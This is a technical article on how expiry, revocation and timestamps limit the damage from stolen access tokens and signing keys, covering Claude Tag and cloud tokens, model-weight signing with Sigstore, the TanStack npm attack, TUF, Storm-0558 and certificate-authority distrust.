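A verifier can check a token locally, using its signature and dates, as a browser checks a certificate. It can also do a central check, looking the token up in the issuer's records. A central check takes time and fails if the records are unreachable, but it can reflect a change made a second ago.

Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that puts Claude agents in Slack channels, relies on local checks. When an agent needs something from a company's own systems, Anthropic issues an identity token that lasts ten minutes, and the agent's request carries the token to a gateway that the company runs. Anthropic issues the token and the customer verifies it, so the two are as separate as a certificate authority and a browser. Anthropic's *Identity token reference* states that nobody can revoke these tokens before they expire. Anthropic publishes no revocation list and offers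 no service for looking up a token. If an administrator disconnects the gateway in Anthropic's console, Claude stops using the gateway at once, but any existing token remains valid for up to ten minutes.

Claude uses each token for about five minutes and then requests another. By the same formula as before, a stolen token works for between 5 and 10 minutes, or 7.5 on average, plus up to a minute if the gateway allows for clock errors. This is far shorter than the 60 hours a Firefox user may wait for a certificate revocation. The company can also act sooner by removing an agent from the list its gateway accepts.

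The ten-minute limit applies only to Anthropic's token. If the agent needs something from AWS or Google Cloud, that company accepts the identity token and issues its own credential, which may last longer. After an administrator disconnects the cloud account, Claude stops using the credential within about a minute, but AWS or Google would still accept it until it expires. Anthropic keeps these credentials in a separate proxy so that code running in Claude's sandbox can't read them.

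Central records don't guarantee revocation either. Google Cloud can look up a service-account token and report when it will expire, but doesn't let customers revoke it. Anthropic issues and verifies its own API access tokens, but they can stay valid after the rule that produced them is gone. Neither company has to tell millions of browsers that a credential has been revoked, as the web does, so early revocation depends largely on what they choose to build. OpenAI's treatment of Codex shows that early revocation is feasible.

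Microsoft combines longer-lived tokens with revocation messages in a system called continuous access evaluation. Ordinary Entra access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes, but Microsoft's 2025 documentation listed lifetimes of up to 28 hours for software that supported the system. When an administrator disables an account, resets a password or ends a user's sessions, Entra notifies services such as Exchange and Teams. Those services then reject the user's token, and the user's software must request a new one from Entra. Microsoft warned that these notifications could take up to 15 minutes to arrive, although services could enforce rules about network location immediately.

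Longer-lived tokens let people keep working through an outage at the identity service, but they also make it important again to detect theft quickly. A stolen one-hour token works for at most 60 minutes. With a 28-hour token and a 15-minute delay before revocation takes effect, the owner can guarantee the same limit only by reporting the theft within 45 minutes. If nobody reports it, the thief may have access for more than a day. In 2025, the system covered programs, rather than people, only when they called Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office data, so it didn't protect programs that called a hosted model.

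Microsoft runs both the identity service and the services that receive its messages. The Shared Signals specifications, which the OpenID Foundation completed in September 2025, define how one company can send another a stream of signed messages about security events, such as the end of a session or a change of password. The foundation maintains widely used login standards. A receiver can request a test message to check that the stream is working. An AI provider could subscribe to its customers' identity providers and cancel an access token when the identity behind it is disabled, which would shorten the 90-minute case to minutes. If the stream failed, the provider would have to choose, like browser makers, between accepting tokens it couldn't confirm and locking customers out.

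### What a thief can still do

An intruder who stays on the machine can keep taking new tokens as old ones expire. The identity provider often delivers new identity tokens to a file that the program reads before each exchange, and an intruder with the same permissions can read that file or copy each new access token. Binding tokens to a certificate, as Google allows for agents, stops a thief from using a copied token elsewhere, unless the thief has also copied the certificate's private key. An intruder can still send requests from the agent's own machine.

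A short-lived token may still give a thief lasting access if it can be used to create something permanent. Some Anthropic access tokens can administer an organisation's account, and Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API* describes how a program with such a token can register identity providers and write rules that grant access. In an hour, a thief could register an identity provider they control and add a rule for it, then obtain new access tokens long after the stolen one expired. Anthropic limits the damage by requiring a person to create any rule that grants administrative access, so the thief would gain lasting use of the models but not lasting control of the account. To end that use, the customer would have to find the thief's rule and archive it.

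Anthropic also warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider. Somebody who controls the provider can have it sign a new token for any program at any time, and it makes no difference that the old ones have expired. Customers can stop this by removing their trust in the provider, if they find out. For Codex, OpenAI revokes access tokens already issued when an administrator changes the keys it should trust. (An attacker who stole an AI company's own token-signing key might not need a customer's identity provider at all.)

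Carelessly written rules carry a smaller version of the same risk. OpenAI advises against accepting every code repository an organisation owns, because an intruder in the least protected one could then get a valid access token. Claude Tag uses one Anthropic issuer for all customers, so a gateway that checks the signature and expiry but not the organisation's name may accept another company's agent.

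Expiry limits the bill from a stolen token well, but it does less to protect stored data. Cabra cites an estimate that a thief running expensive models could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. At that rate, a thief with 31 minutes left on a one-hour token would run up about $1,000. But Anthropic's default permission lets a token read the customer's uploaded files as well as call models, and a thief may be able to copy the important files in the first few minutes. Customers can choose a narrower permission that covers only model calls. Expiry also doesn't necessarily stop work that an agent has already handed to another system.

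Federation also can't protect a fixed key that the customer keeps. Anthropic still accepts API keys, and its software uses a key instead of federation when both are available. A program may therefore keep using its old key after the customer sets up federation. Anthropic tells customers to remove the key from every place that supplies it, check which credential the program is using, and then delete the key.

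Many of the people who leak keys may never switch to short-lived tokens. GitGuardian found that 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 had made their first contribution that year. A beginner running a script on a laptop is unlikely to have an identity provider for programs, and some services reserve federation for larger customers. For example, OpenRouter offers it only on Business and Enterprise plans (*Workload identity federation*). Anthropic offers individual developers a login command that avoids fixed keys, but for anyone who still wants a fixed key, the simplest protection is an expiration date. If a customer replaces a 30-day key on its last day, a thief who copied it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. That is about 700 times as long as with a one-hour token, but the thief's access ends even if the owner never learns of the theft.

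## Does expiry help when the key that signs model weights is stolen?

Expiry stops a stolen access token from working because the provider checks the token at every request. A downloader may check the signature on a model's weights only once, perhaps years after the developer signed them, and the developer wants that check to succeed even if the signing key's certificate has expired.

### The time of signing

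A web server signs something new each time a visitor connects, so the browser only needs to know whether the certificate is valid now. But the signature on a model never changes. If verifiers applied the browser's rule, every model would fail the check once its developer's certificate expired. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, points out that developers would then need certificates lasting months or years and would have to re-sign their files periodically, while users kept fetching the new certificates. The alternative is to accept a signature if the certificate was valid when the developer signed. If *b* and *e* are the certificate's start and end dates and *s* is the time of signing, the verifier requires

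*b* ≤ *s* ≤ *e*.

This condition doesn't involve today's date, so a signature that meets it once will always meet it.

But the verifier doesn't know *s*. The signing software can write a date next to the signature, but whoever has the private key chooses that date. Suppose a developer's certificate expired in January 2026 and a thief finds the key on an old laptop in June. The thief alters a model, signs it and dates the signature December 2025. The signature is mathematically correct, and the date falls within the certificate's validity period. Backdating makes the end date worthless, because the thief can keep doing it for as long as anyone trusts the certificate.

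A timestamp authority can prevent backdating. The signer sends it a hash of the signature, and the authority adds the current time and signs the two together. Nobody can hash a signature that doesn't exist yet, so the signature must have been made no later than the timestamp. If the timestamp falls before the certificate's end date, the signature does too. A thief who signs in June, after the certificate has expired, can only get a June timestamp, which falls after the end date.

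Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature rather than the file. A timestamp on the weights would prove only that the weights existed by that time. A thief could timestamp an altered model in December, steal the key in June and then sign the model.

Other signing systems use the same combination. Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management* explains that its service issues short-lived certificates and needs timestamps to keep signatures valid after they expire. The maximum lifetime of conventional, publicly trusted certificates for signing software also fell in March 2026, from 39 months to 460 days.

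### Signing a list of files

OpenSSF Model Signing, the format that Maruseac and colleagues introduced in June 2025, treats a model as a collection of files. Besides the weights, there may be configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. Signing and checking take four steps:

1. The developer's program computes a hash of each file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
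3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, along with what a verifier needs to check it, such as a certificate.
4. The downloader's program checks the signature, hashes its own copy of each file and compares the results with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a small IBM model. The signed model passes verification at first, but deleting one configuration file makes the next check fail, even though the weights haven't changed. Red Hat explains that signing each file separately would be less safe, because somebody could combine files from different releases and every signature would still be valid.

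A manifest also saves work with large models. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that a computer can hash many files at once, and that people who need only some of the files can check just those. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory. The second check catches any changes made on the user's machine since the first.

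The format lets the developer choose how to sign. The simplest option is a bare key pair, which has no certificate and so no expiry date. A downloader who trusts the public key will accept anything signed with the private key until someone tells them to stop. A developer can instead use a certificate, either self-signed or from a certificate authority, and keep the private key in a hardware device that never releases it. The signature file can hold a timestamp, but the project's software has not always been able to obtain one for an ordinary certificate. Without a timestamp, the developer has to choose between signatures that stop working when the certificate expires and signatures that a thief can backdate.

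### Certificates that last ten minutes

The default option is Sigstore, which replaces the long-lived key with a sign-in:

1. The developer signs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated job can instead present an identity token from the platform it runs on, as programs do when they exchange one for access to a hosted model.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair in memory. The private key never goes onto the disk or to Sigstore.
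3. The program sends the public key and identity token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the key to the developer's account or automated job and lasts ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a transparency log of signatures. The log or a timestamp authority supplies evidence of the time.

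The downloader must specify the expected identity, such as an email address or a specific automated job in a code repository, and the provider that vouches for it. The downloader's program then checks that the certificate names that identity, that the log contains the signature, and that the signing time falls within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes that anyone can still make this check after the certificate has expired, as it nearly always will have.

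The trusted time originally came from Rekor's own clock, which outsiders couldn't verify. The recorded time was also outside the part of the log that reveals tampering, so somebody could have changed it unnoticed. Sigstore later added support for signed timestamps from separate authorities. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version of the log no longer supplies signed timestamps, and signing programs get them from a dedicated service instead.

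The verifier's software must also require a signed time. Some versions of Sigstore's Python software accepted an unsigned time from the signature file, according to OSV's *sigstore has insufficient validation of integration timestamp during verification* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The entry rates the flaw as low severity. The model-signing program uses this software, but its version 1.1.1, from October 2025, requires a release with the fix.

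A thief gains little from one of Sigstore's throwaway keys, because they would have to copy it from memory and use it within ten minutes. Stealing the developer's sign-in or getting into the automated job is more useful, since either lets the thief obtain new certificates. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that Fulcio might issue certificates to someone who has compromised an account, and relies on Fulcio's public log to expose them. Verifiers reject any certificate missing from that log, so the thief can't keep a usable one secret.

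But somebody has to read the logs, and Sigstore leaves this to account owners. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises model developers to watch for signatures under their own names. The new version of Rekor has no search index, so an owner needs a program that monitors the log.

A long-lived key lets its owner sign without depending on an outside service or making anything about the signing public. But the owner has to protect the key for years, and has no complete record of what a thief signed with it. A developer can also run a private copy of Sigstore, which keeps the records in-house but leaves fewer outsiders to notice problems.

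### Who signs models and who checks them

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major model hub to offer verifiable signatures at scale. There doesn't seem to be a public count of signed models on Hugging Face or other large hubs, so it is hard to say what share of published models are signed.

It is also unclear whether any large hub verifies signatures when developers upload models. CoSAI recommends that hubs do so and reject suspicious files. When Sigstore launched version 1.0 of the model-signing program, it said the program could support checks by Hugging Face and Kaggle. Red Hat said it hoped for integration with Hugging Face. The October 2025 release still had the label "alpha", meaning an early version. Sigstore has also announced a tool for validating models in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across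 many machines.

CoSAI thinks a hub's checks add only limited value for downloaders, because downloaders should verify the signature themselves. But many probably won't, and the hub's check would protect them. For most published models, an attacker publishing altered weights with no signature is probably still a bigger danger than a stolen signing key, because users who don't expect a signature won't notice that it's missing.

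### A key stolen on day 0

Suppose a developer signs models with a key whose certificate lasts two years. A thief copies the key on day 0, when the certificate has a year left. The developer discovers the theft on day 30 and revokes the certificate at once.

A user checks four models on day 60. The developer signed one good model 100 days before the theft and another on day 10. The thief signed a bad model on day 5 and another on day 45.

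**Without timestamps**, a user who learns of the revocation can't tell which signatures were made before the theft. The safe choice is to reject all four models, which means the developer has to re-sign both good ones with a new key. If the user's software relies on the dates written next to the signatures, it still accepts the good model signed before the theft, but the thief can get both bad models accepted by backdating their signatures. Makers of ordinary software face a similar problem, as OpenAI did when it replaced the certificates that sign its apps.

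**With timestamps**, the developer can revoke the certificate as of day 0, and the older good model still passes verification. A proposal on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) works this way. The revocation notice would include the time of the last signature known to precede the theft, and the developer would re-sign any later releases with a new key. The good model from day 10 therefore fails until the developer re-signs it, which takes little computing. Both bad models fail because the thief can't get a timestamp from before day 0.

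This works only if the developer dates the theft correctly. If the developer uses the date of discovery, day 30, the bad model from day 5 is still accepted. If the developer can tell from the logs only that the theft happened in the previous six months, the careful choice is to date it to six months ago and re-sign everything signed since then.

**With ten-minute certificates**, the result depends on what the thief took. A thief who took only a throwaway key could sign a bad model in the few minutes before the certificate expires on day 0, but not on day 5 or day 45. The good models are unaffected, because each has its own key and certificate. A thief who took the developer's sign-in can get a new certificate on day 5 and sign a bad model with it. The developer locks the thief out on day 30, which prevents the signature on day 45. But the bad model from day 5 has a valid certificate, a correct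 timestamp and an entry in the log, so the user accepts it.

| Design | Does the user learn of the theft? | Good model, before theft | Good model, day 10 | Bad model, day 5 | Bad model, day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year key, no timestamps | Yes | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Two-year key, no timestamps | No | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Two-year key, timestamps | Yes | Accepted | Rejected until re-signed | Rejected | Rejected |
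| Two-year key, timestamps | No | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Ten-minute certificates, throwaway key stolen | No | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Ten-minute certificates, sign-in stolen | No | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

When a two-year key is stolen, users are protected only if they hear about the theft. If the developer uses ten-minute certificates instead, it can stop further signing without telling users anything. Short-lived certificates have the same benefit on the web, and Sigstore's *Security Model* says that Fulcio issues them to avoid the need for revocation.

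The two-year certificate expires on day 365. Suppose a user never heard about the theft. If the signatures have no timestamps and the user's software requires a currently valid certificate, it rejects all four models from that day. If the signatures have timestamps, it keeps accepting all four. Timestamps are meant to keep good signatures valid after a certificate expires, but they do the same for any signature the thief made before then.

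### Valid attestations on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, an attacker used TanStack's own release system to publish malicious software, much as in the example of the stolen sign-in. TanStack makes free components for web applications and distributes them through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Malicious code running inside TanStack's automated release job took the identity token that the job used for publishing, rather than a fixed npm token.

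The packages came with provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a package was built. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis from the project that defines a widely used standard for such statements, confirmed that the attestations were cryptographically valid. The attacker had used the stolen token to sign them through Sigstore. The attestations named the correct code repository, release job and branch, so a user who checked for the expected source would have accepted them. Each malicious version was signed and published within minutes, so the certificate's ten-minute lifetime did not prevent the attack.

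SLSA says npm's attestations reach only its Build Level 2, although some reports said Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build system but doesn't require it to isolate one job from another. At Level 3, a job must not be able to affect later jobs or reach the credentials that sign its attestation, and SLSA argues that this would have prevented the attack. It also concedes that no standard of this kind can show whether the code that ran was the code the developers intended.

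The release jobs showed a warning sign outside the signatures. Both jobs failed because the malicious code broke the project's tests, yet new packages appeared while they ran. SLSA says an alert for this combination would have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no alerts of its own and learned of the attack from an outside researcher 20 to 30 minutes after the packages appeared. It considered itself lucky, since a more careful attacker who left the tests working could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

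Removing the packages took longer than finding them. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the versions itself, because npm doesn't let a developer remove a package that other packages depend on. Instead, TanStack marked them as deprecated, which warns users but doesn't block installation, and asked npm's staff to delete the files. TanStack says this left people able to install them for hours longer.

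GitHub (2026) advised users to return to versions released before 19:00 UTC that day. This is the rule from the timestamp example, with npm's publication records as the trusted time. For most of the packages, that meant a version from 15 March.

The malicious code also collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed it, and used stolen access to spread to other projects. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral. The software maker Grafana Labs was among the companies hit on 11 May. Outside investigators, who began work on 1 June, found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code the company delivered to users, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

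The same could happen to a model. Sigstore recommends that training systems sign their models automatically, so an intruder in the training system could get a valid signature on altered weights. One of SLSA's suggested remedies, having independent groups rebuild software from the same source and compare the results, would be hard to apply to a large model. The groups would have to repeat the training, which few could afford and which might not produce identical weights.

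### Cancelling a signature already made

Short-lived certificates limit how long a thief can sign, but they don't cancel signatures the thief has already made, so the developer has to tell users which models to reject or give them a current list of models to accept.

A deny list names bad files, for example by their hashes. OSV's *MAL-2026-3478* (2026) identifies the affected versions of one of the malicious TanStack packages. The OSV database imported this entry at 01:08 UTC on 12 May, a little under six hours after the attack. Software that checks the database can reject those versions, whatever attestations they have.

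Deny lists work better with short-lived certificates. A thief who still has a working key can change a single number in the weights and sign the model again, and the new file will have a hash that isn't on the list. Once the certificate expires and the thief can't sign any more, the number of bad models stops growing. If every signature also has to appear in a transparency log, the developer can go through the entries from day 0 to day 30 and find all of the thief's signatures. With a two-year key and no log, the developer may never know how many models the thief signed.

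But a deny list has to reach users, as a revocation list does. If somebody blocks the update, or the user's machine is offline, the software continues to accept the bad model. A hub can remove the file so that nobody can download it there, even if they don't check the list. Removal doesn't affect copies that people already have or can get elsewhere.

The developer can also move to a new identity, for example by signing from a different account, and ask users to stop accepting the old one. Each user has to change their own settings, because the verifying program accepts whichever identity the user specifies. The program then rejects everything the thief signed, including models nobody has found yet. It also rejects good models signed under the old identity until the developer re-signs them. A user could instead accept the old identity only for signatures timestamped before day 0, which keeps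 the older good models.

### Lists that expire

The Update Framework (TUF) is a published design for distributing software safely. It gives users a signed list of the files they should currently accept and puts expiry dates on the list. Sigstore follows it when distributing its own public keys. TUF divides the work among four roles, which have separate keys:

| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The public keys that users should trust for each role, and how many signatures each role needs |
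| Targets | The list of current files, with their sizes and hashes |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists, so that nobody can combine lists from different dates |
| Timestamp | A small file that identifies the latest snapshot and expires soon |

The root keys change rarely, so several people can keep them offline. The timestamp key has to be on a server that signs a new file automatically, perhaps every few hours. TUF's timestamp role proves that a list is recent enough, unlike a timestamp authority, which proves that a signature is old enough.

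An attacker who controls a user's network might send the user an old list that still includes a bad model. If the list is older than the one the user already has, the user's software rejects it because its version number is lower. If the attacker blocks all updates, the timestamp file eventually expires and the software won't install anything until it gets a new one. A new user has no earlier list to compare it with, so expiry is the main protection.

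In the day-0 example, suppose the stolen key belongs to the targets role and the timestamp file lasts for one day. On day 30, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that replaces the stolen key. The developer uses the new key to sign a list of only the two good models, and the other roles sign their files to match. One signature covers every model on the list. An attacker who blocks the update can show a user the old list until day 31 at the latest. After that, the user accepts both good models and rejects both bad ones. Among the earlier designs, only ten-minute certificates achieved this without re-signing or a deny list, and only if the thief had taken just a throwaway key.

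TUF is safer than a deny list when an update doesn't arrive, because a user with an expired TUF list installs nothing, while a user with an old deny list accepts the bad model. The drawback, as with short-lived certificates, is that if the timestamp server is down for longer than its file stays valid, nobody can install even a good model.

OpenSSF Model Signing covers the files within one model, so a developer or hub would have to provide the list of current models separately. The list also protects users only when their software checks it. TUF usually runs in a program that downloads updates, so a company that installed the bad model on day 6 will keep running it unless the program that loads the weights checks the current list each time. That program would then need a connection at least once a day, so this wouldn't work on machines that stay offline for months.

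## What happens when the issuer's own key is stolen?

Short-lived credentials move the risk of theft towards the issuer. A stolen one-hour token works for an hour at most, but a thief who copies the key that signs the tokens can keep making new ones and choose the name, permissions and dates in each. The exposure window then ends only when verifiers stop accepting the issuer's public key, however short the tokens' lifetime is.

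An issuer's key can also be easier to exploit than a website's. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, points out that a thief with the private key for google.com still has to pose as Google's server to do much damage. With the key of a company that signs people in, the thief can directly access any mailbox or file store that accepts the company's tokens.

### Why issuer keys last for years

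A certificate authority that changes its root key has to get the new public key into every browser, phone and program that stores the old one, whereas a site that changes its key only has to update its own servers. Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig (2016), in *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)*, found that some root certificates were valid for up to 30 years, including one on Mozilla's list that runs until July 2042.

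Browser makers have since set an age limit on root keys used to vouch for websites. The limit is 15 years under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) and Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, although both companies are phasing it in. Google also recommends that authorities apply to replace a root within five years of its first appearance in Chrome.

A planned replacement doesn't have to wait for every browser to update. The authority uses its old root key to sign a certificate for the new one, so a copy of Chrome that knows only the old root accepts the new one too. After a theft this method is unsafe, because the thief can use the old key to vouch for a key of their own. (TUF reduces this danger by letting a developer require signatures from several root keys.)

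### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to sign tokens that let them read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft, which links the hackers to China, called the group Storm-0558 at the time and renamed it Antique Typhoon in 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, found that the hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals (*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, 2024). They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

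Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com. It should not have opened business or government mailboxes. But in 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in a common list, and left developers to check which accounts each key was for. *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (Microsoft, 2023) explains that Microsoft's software libraries checked a token's signature but not whether its key was for that type of account. When the mail system switched to the common list in 2022, its developers assumed that the libraries did both checks. From then on, the consumer key could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Wiz concluded that the key could also have been used to forge tokens for consumer accounts on Teams, OneDrive and other companies' applications,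 though Microsoft knew of no use beyond email.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, and the key's certificate expired on 4 April 2021. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, but it stopped these manual replacements in 2021 after a major outage linked to the procedure. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. Microsoft (2023) describes the stolen key as "inactive", but the key stayed on the published list until the summer of 2023. Applications trusted the keys on that list and evidently ignored the end date in the certificate, so the key worked for more than seven years instead of the intended five.

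The first known break-in was on 15 May 2023, although the Board heard that the intrusion might have started before Microsoft's logs begin. The State Department noticed odd activity on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. It had set up its own alert, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft says it blocked tokens signed with the key from its business webmail on 27 June, replaced the key on 29 June and finished blocking it for consumers on 3 July. The Board says the key was invalidated on 24 June, which seems inconsistent with its finding that Microsoft identified the key's role on about 26 June. By Microsoft's dates, the hackers could read business mail for 43 days: 32 before anyone reported the problem and 11 more before Microsoft blocked the key.

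Microsoft had to block the stolen key and also stop token renewals, because the hackers had exchanged forged tokens for genuine ones from the mail system. A design flaw let them renew the genuine tokens by presenting an earlier token.

An expiry date protects people only if verifiers enforce it. If Microsoft's services had rejected the 2016 key after its end date, the key would have stopped working more than two years before the first known break-in. The Board concluded that automatic replacement, or even an alert about old keys, would have kept the key from being valid in 2023. The hackers might still have found another way in, since nobody knows when or how they got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft said the most likely source was a file saved when a signing system crashed in April 2021. It corrected this in March 2024 because it had never found a crash file containing the key. Because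 Microsoft didn't know how the hackers got the key, it couldn't be certain they had taken only one.

The Board recommended that cloud companies replace signing keys automatically and often, for example every month. As with a 30-day API key, that would limit a thief to about 15 days on average, if verifiers stop accepting each old key on time. The Board also suggested using separate keys for each customer, so that one theft exposes only one customer, and keeping a database of every token the company issues. A forged token fails a check against this database even if its signature is valid, because the company never recorded issuing it. Other companies that accept its tokens still have to rely on the signature.

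### Too big to be revoked

A certificate authority's stolen key is a harder problem, because honest sites also depend on it. In March 2013, a single GoDaddy key had signed 26% of all valid website certificates, according to a study cited by Szalachowski and colleagues, who call such authorities "too big to be revoked". If somebody had stolen that key, browsers could have protected visitors only by rejecting about a quarter of all encrypted sites.

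DigiNotar and Comodo were both certificate authorities that suffered attacks. All the major platforms stopped trusting DigiNotar in 2011, and it went bankrupt. Browsers continued to trust Comodo, which by 2015 had about a third of the market. Removing Comodo would have disrupted far more sites, though size was probably not the only reason for the different treatment, because the breaches also differed in severity.

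One remedy is to give intermediate certificates shorter lives. Each site's server sends the intermediate with the site's own certificate, so browsers don't need to store it. An authority can replace an intermediate without updating any browsers, and can keep the root key offline between replacements. Google now encourages authorities to do this, partly so that fewer sites depend on any single intermediate.

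An intermediate certificate has to stay valid until the last certificate it signs expires. If an authority uses an intermediate for 90 days to sign 47-day certificates, the intermediate needs to last at least 137 days. With 160-hour certificates, 97 days are enough. If a thief steals the intermediate's key, the key stops being useful when the intermediate expires, whatever dates the thief has put in the certificates, provided the authority doesn't certify the same key again. The expiry doesn't stop a thief who has the root key, which can sign new intermediates.

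Browser makers can also remove an authority from their lists of trusted roots. Google did this to Symantec, a large authority, in two stages in 2018. Two months before the first stage, *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (arkadiyt, 2018) scanned about a million sites that supported encrypted connections. About 10% of them, including icloud.com and tesla.com, still had certificates that Chrome was going to reject that year. Visitors to any site that didn't replace its certificate in time would see a full-page error (Chromium, *Symantec Legacy PKI*).

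Each maker of browsers or other software has to cut off an issuer separately. Chrome stopped accepting new certificates from the authority Entrust on 11 November 2024, Apple on 15 November and Mozilla on 30 November, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust. Java, which many business programs run on, needed its own change (Mullan, in *Distrust TLS server certificates issued after Oct 2024*).

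### Distrust after a given date

The Entrust cut-offs affected only new certificates. An authority or a thief could backdate a certificate, so the browser checks the certificate's receipts from transparency logs, which show when each log received it. *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains that at least one receipt must predate the cut-off. Old certificates keep working until they expire, after which the browser maker can remove the root without breaking anything.

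This is now Chrome's standard way to phase out an authority. Google lost confidence in Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, for example, over what it called "patterns of concerning behavior", and Chrome rejects certificates they issued after 31 July 2025. Earlier certificates were unaffected, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates*. Shorter lifetimes speed up the process. Under the current limit, the last trusted certificate expires within 200 days of the cutoff, and under the 2029 limit it will expire within 47.

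After a key theft, the browser maker can set the cut-off in the past, just before the thief's first certificate. Major browsers don't accept certificates without a log receipt, so the date of the first misuse matters more than the date of the theft. Szalachowski and colleagues proposed finding the first misuse by searching the logs for the earliest certificate that the authority didn't issue itself.

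Setting the cut-off in the past also rejects every legitimate certificate issued after it, and shorter lifetimes make this damage worse. Suppose the authority discovers the misuse after 30 days. If its customers renew every 60 days, half of them have renewed since the cut-off and will lose their current certificate, but if they renew every 80 hours, all of them will. They would all need a certificate from another key at once, which is feasible only if their software can switch authorities automatically.

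*How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* argues that the logs have made authorities' keys much less attractive to steal, because false certificates now leave a public record. Most removals today are for repeated rule-breaking. Tokens for AI services have no such public log, so outsiders cannot see that a thief is forging them, and verifiers have no independent evidence of when an issuer signed one. But token issuers are easier to revoke than certificate authorities, because a program can replace a one-hour token in seconds. An issuer can therefore withdraw a stolen key outright and sign new tokens with another.

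### Published key sets

That works because services that check tokens, called verifiers, usually download the issuer's public keys instead of having them built in. The issuer publishes its current keys at a fixed web address, in a file called a key set, and gives each key an ID. Every token carries the ID of the key that signed it. The verifier keeps a copy of the key set (a cache) to avoid downloading it for every token, and checks each token with the key whose ID matches.

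When a customer exchanges an identity token for access to Claude, the customer's identity provider is the issuer and Anthropic is the verifier. If the provider starts signing with a new key immediately after publishing it, exchanges can fail for up to a minute while Anthropic refreshes its copy of the provider's keys. To avoid this, Anthropic advises publishing a new key at least 15 minutes before using it and keeping the old one published until every token it signed has expired. With one-hour identity tokens, a provider that publishes a new key at 12:00 can start using it at 12:15 and remove the old one at 13:15.

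After a theft, the provider should remove the old key at once, without the 15 minutes' notice. This causes little disruption. Anthropic's software renews an access token with about 90 seconds to spare, so a program that keeps retrying can get through a one-minute failure without interruption. A program that starts during that minute has to wait.

Customers can also upload the provider's public keys to Anthropic, for example when their provider isn't reachable from the internet. Anthropic never refreshes these keys. If the provider replaces a stolen key and nobody updates the uploaded copy, Anthropic will refuse the provider's genuine tokens and keep accepting the thief's, though the refusals should alert the customer.

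### How long a removed key still works

A verifier that downloaded the key set just before the provider removed the stolen key can go on accepting forged tokens until it refreshes its copy. If it refreshes every *C*, that takes up to *C*, or *C*/2 on average. A thief who exchanges a forged identity token at the last moment then gets an access token that lasts for *A*, so access can continue for up to

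*C* + *A*

after the removal. Anthropic's limit of one hour on identity tokens doesn't change this, because the thief can forge a fresh one for each exchange.

Anthropic's documentation gives the one-minute figure for new keys but no cache time for removed ones, so the table's use of one minute for both is an assumption. The table compares that minute with a daily refresh. After the Storm-0558 attack, Microsoft advised refreshing at least that often, according to Wiz.

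| Verifier refreshes its copy | Forged identity tokens work for up to | Access lasts up to, with 10-minute access tokens | Access lasts up to, with 1-hour access tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 1 minute | 11 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Every day | 24 hours | 24 hours 10 minutes | 25 hours |
| Never | Until someone removes the key by hand | 10 minutes after that | 1 hour after that |

Nearly all the remaining exposure comes from access tokens the thief has already obtained if the cache lasts one minute, and from the cache itself if it is refreshed daily.

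If the verifier refuses tokens when its copy of the key set is out of date, a thief can't extend the exposure by blocking the download. Anthropic lists a failed download and a stale key set among the reasons for a refused exchange, so it seems to hard-fail, while most browsers chose to soft-fail. But with hard-fail, an outage at the provider's key address can stop programs from renewing their access.

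For Claude Tag, the product that puts agents in Slack channels, the roles are reversed, with Anthropic signing the identity tokens and its customers' gateways verifying them. Anthropic says gateways should download the key set again when a token has an unfamiliar key ID. Gateways then get new keys quickly, but a token forged with the stolen key has a familiar ID, so it doesn't trigger a download. A busy gateway will soon receive a genuine token signed with the replacement key, and will drop the stolen key if its software then replaces the entire cached key set. An idle gateway may keep accepting the stolen key until its cache expires, so it also needs a short cache time.

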